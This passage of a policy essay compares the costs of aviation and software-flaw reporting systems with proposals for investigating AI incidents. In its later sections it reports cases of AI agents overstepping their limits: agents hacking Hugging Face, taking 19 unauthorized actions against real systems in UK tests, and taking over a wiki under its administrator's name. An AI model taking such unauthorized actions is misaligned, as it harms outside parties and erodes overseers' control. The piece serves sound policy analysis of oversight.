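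People who report incidents get protection instead of payment. A federal rule, quoted in NASA (2021), bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. The FAA also waives fines and licence suspensions for people who broke a rule by accident, reported it within ten days and have no other violation on record in the past five years. It can still find that they broke the rule. The government gives up very little by doing this, since it would have learned of few of these mistakes otherwise.

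In a September 2025 filing, NASA expected up to 126,000 aviation reports a year and another 4,000 from a sister system for railways. Airlines with their own reporting schemes would forward about 85% of the aviation reports. Each report takes about half an hour to write. NASA values the reporters' time at $3.33 million a year, or about $26 a report.

Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year for each system, or $24 per aviation report and $750 per railway report. The railway figure is higher because a reporting system needs experts and software however few people use it. A reporting system for AI incidents would probably start out closer to the railway figure.

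Two analysts screen every report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event, sometimes phone reporters for details, and remove anything that could identify them. NASA then destroys the originals and puts selected reports in a free public database. By the end of 2023 the system had received almost 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or one for every 278 reports.

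A single good report can be enough to prompt an alert. In 2023, NASA issued an alert about two charts that gave different directions for the same holding pattern near Chicago, and the FAA arranged to correct them. NASA can't order such corrections, so the system depends on others to act on its alerts.

Copying this system for AI would be cheap, but it might not keep reports anonymous. A report from one of many thousands of airline pilots is hard to trace. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so rivals and journalists could often guess which one a report was about, even if it wasn't named. The protection would work better for individual employees, because there are more of them, as long as it also protected them from their employers.

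### What aviation pays for investigations

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with serious accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) asks for $145 million to employ the equivalent of 445 full-time staff, plus $42 million to move its headquarters. The agency handles more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and helps with about 450 foreign ones.

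Dividing the $145 million by those 1,750 cases gives about $83,000 per case. This figure is rough, because the agency has other duties and the average combines small-plane crashes with airliner disasters, but it is more than 3,000 times what NASA spends per aviation report.

| Step | Cost per case | Who bears it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a report to NASA | About $26 of the reporter's time | The reporter |
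| Processing an aviation report | About $24 | The US government |
| An average NTSB case | About $83,000 | The US government |
| METR's part of the Hugging Face investigation | About $400,000 of computing, plus staff | OpenAI for the computing, METR's donors for the staff |

Airlines and manufacturers also lend specialists to NTSB investigations at their own expense. These specialists know the equipment best, and lending them gives the companies a chance to influence the findings, but the agency writes the conclusions. Federal law bars the use of the agency's reports in lawsuits for damages, so a frank report costs the company at fault less.

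The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand evidence but can't regulate anyone. Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974, so it can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of that department, without criticising its own parent department. The NTSB has issued 15,682 safety recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients, and any airline in the world can read them for free.

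Taxpayer-funded incident research, like taxpayer-funded AI testing, can lose staff even when the work gets no easier. A federal hiring freeze and departures cut the staff of the NTSB, which investigates aviation accidents, from 445 in the 2024 fiscal year to 416 by September 2025.

### How the list of software flaws nearly lost its funder

Almost everyone in software security uses a shared record called the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. It gives each publicly known flaw an identification number, so that a software maker, a hospital and a security company can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the programme, and one government agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), pays for it.

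On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that funding for the CVE program would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months, which moved the funding deadline to March 2026.

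Security companies earn far more than that from products that rely on the list. But while CISA was paying, each of them could use it for free, and a contribution from any one company would mostly have helped its competitors. The near miss did prompt some of them to act. daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* mentions private firms that reserved blocks of CVE numbers. It also mentions a separate database that the EU launched, which an EU law had already called for. These are sensible precautions, but competing lists would lose much of the value of a common one.

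The March deadline passed without a crisis after CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that the programme's board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", and that CISA described the programme as fully funded. According to the article, the programme appears to have moved from optional spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. That is an improvement, but the programme still has one main funder, and even board members know little about the new contract.

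A funder who pays only for finding software flaws may mainly create unpaid repair work for the people who maintain the software, many of them volunteers. AI incident reporting could have a similar problem if companies must file reports and nobody has time to read them.

### Databases that depend on the news

The AI Incident Database collects public accounts of harm from AI systems. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the database and accepts donations. UL Research Institutes, which grew out of an old insurance-industry testing laboratory, became a partner in 2023. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026.

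The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* tracks AI incidents and hazards by automatically scanning news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gets most of its money from its member governments.

Both projects can run cheaply because news organizations have already paid for the reporting. They are useful for tracking harms that victims can see, such as fraud using faked voices, but much less useful for near misses inside a developer, which journalists generally don't know about. Their counts also depend on what editors find interesting. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, and neither trend shows whether AI systems are failing more often.

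### What the reporting laws pay for

Four sets of rules require developers to report serious incidents, or soon will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally gives them 15 days. New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law, SB 315, both take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes the three state laws as versions of one template.

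Illinois will require an incident report within 72 hours, and a warning to the authorities within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer could probably write it in an afternoon. That keeps the cost of reporting low, but the report won't explain why the incident happened.

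The Illinois law also covers few near misses. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An agent that broke into another company and hurt nobody would probably qualify only if it had deceived its own developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. NASA's system, by contrast, leaves out accidents and collects the mistakes that come before them.

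Starting in 2029, the Illinois emergency management agency will publish a yearly summary of anonymous, combined findings. Large developers will pay a share of the agency's administrative costs, in effect a small levy. That money could pay staff to read and compare reports, but the law doesn't set any aside for investigations.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and asks the developer to analyse the root cause. Companies that sign the code therefore pay for an analysis, but they carry it out themselves and have reason to prefer a cause that is cheap to fix. None of the four sets of rules funds outside investigations.

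### Who investigated in 2026

Without such money, outside investigators need an invitation from the developer and funding from someone else. Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked, and a week later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible, which it hadn't known until it checked. OpenAI and two outside research groups published their reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the period METR studied, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR took no payment from OpenAI, so its donors paid for the staff. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, which an accident investigator would normally want to examine.

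The UK's AI Security Institute investigated an incident in its own testing. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in early August that Anthropic and OpenAI agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions during cyber tests that involved real outside systems. British taxpayers paid for both the tests and the investigation. The institute deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing account, but it was investigating its own precautions, the kind of conflict of interest that Congress tried to avoid by separating the NTSB from the Department of Transportation.

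Disclosure took longest where no outsider had reported the incident. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and were using its administrator's name by 26 May, but the public heard about it only in early September. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known for many months. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had already gone public, so OpenAI had much less chance to keep quiet.

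A permanent investigator for AI could run 50 investigations a year for about $25 million, assuming each costs $0.5 million, roughly what METR's Hugging Face investigation cost. That is about a sixth of the NTSB's budget and two and a half times what the US government's AI testing center gets. A confidential reporting system like NASA's might add $3 million. Thorough inquiries into how training caused a model's behaviour would cost more, since METR expects them to take weeks or months.

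If the developer whose model failed had to pay for the investigation, admitting an incident would cost it $0.5 million in addition to bringing publicity, and the developers with the most to report would have the strongest reason to stay silent. Funding investigations through a levy on all developers, or from taxes, avoids that problem. An investigator would also need the power to demand logs, because a developer can withhold them even when it doesn't pay for the investigation.
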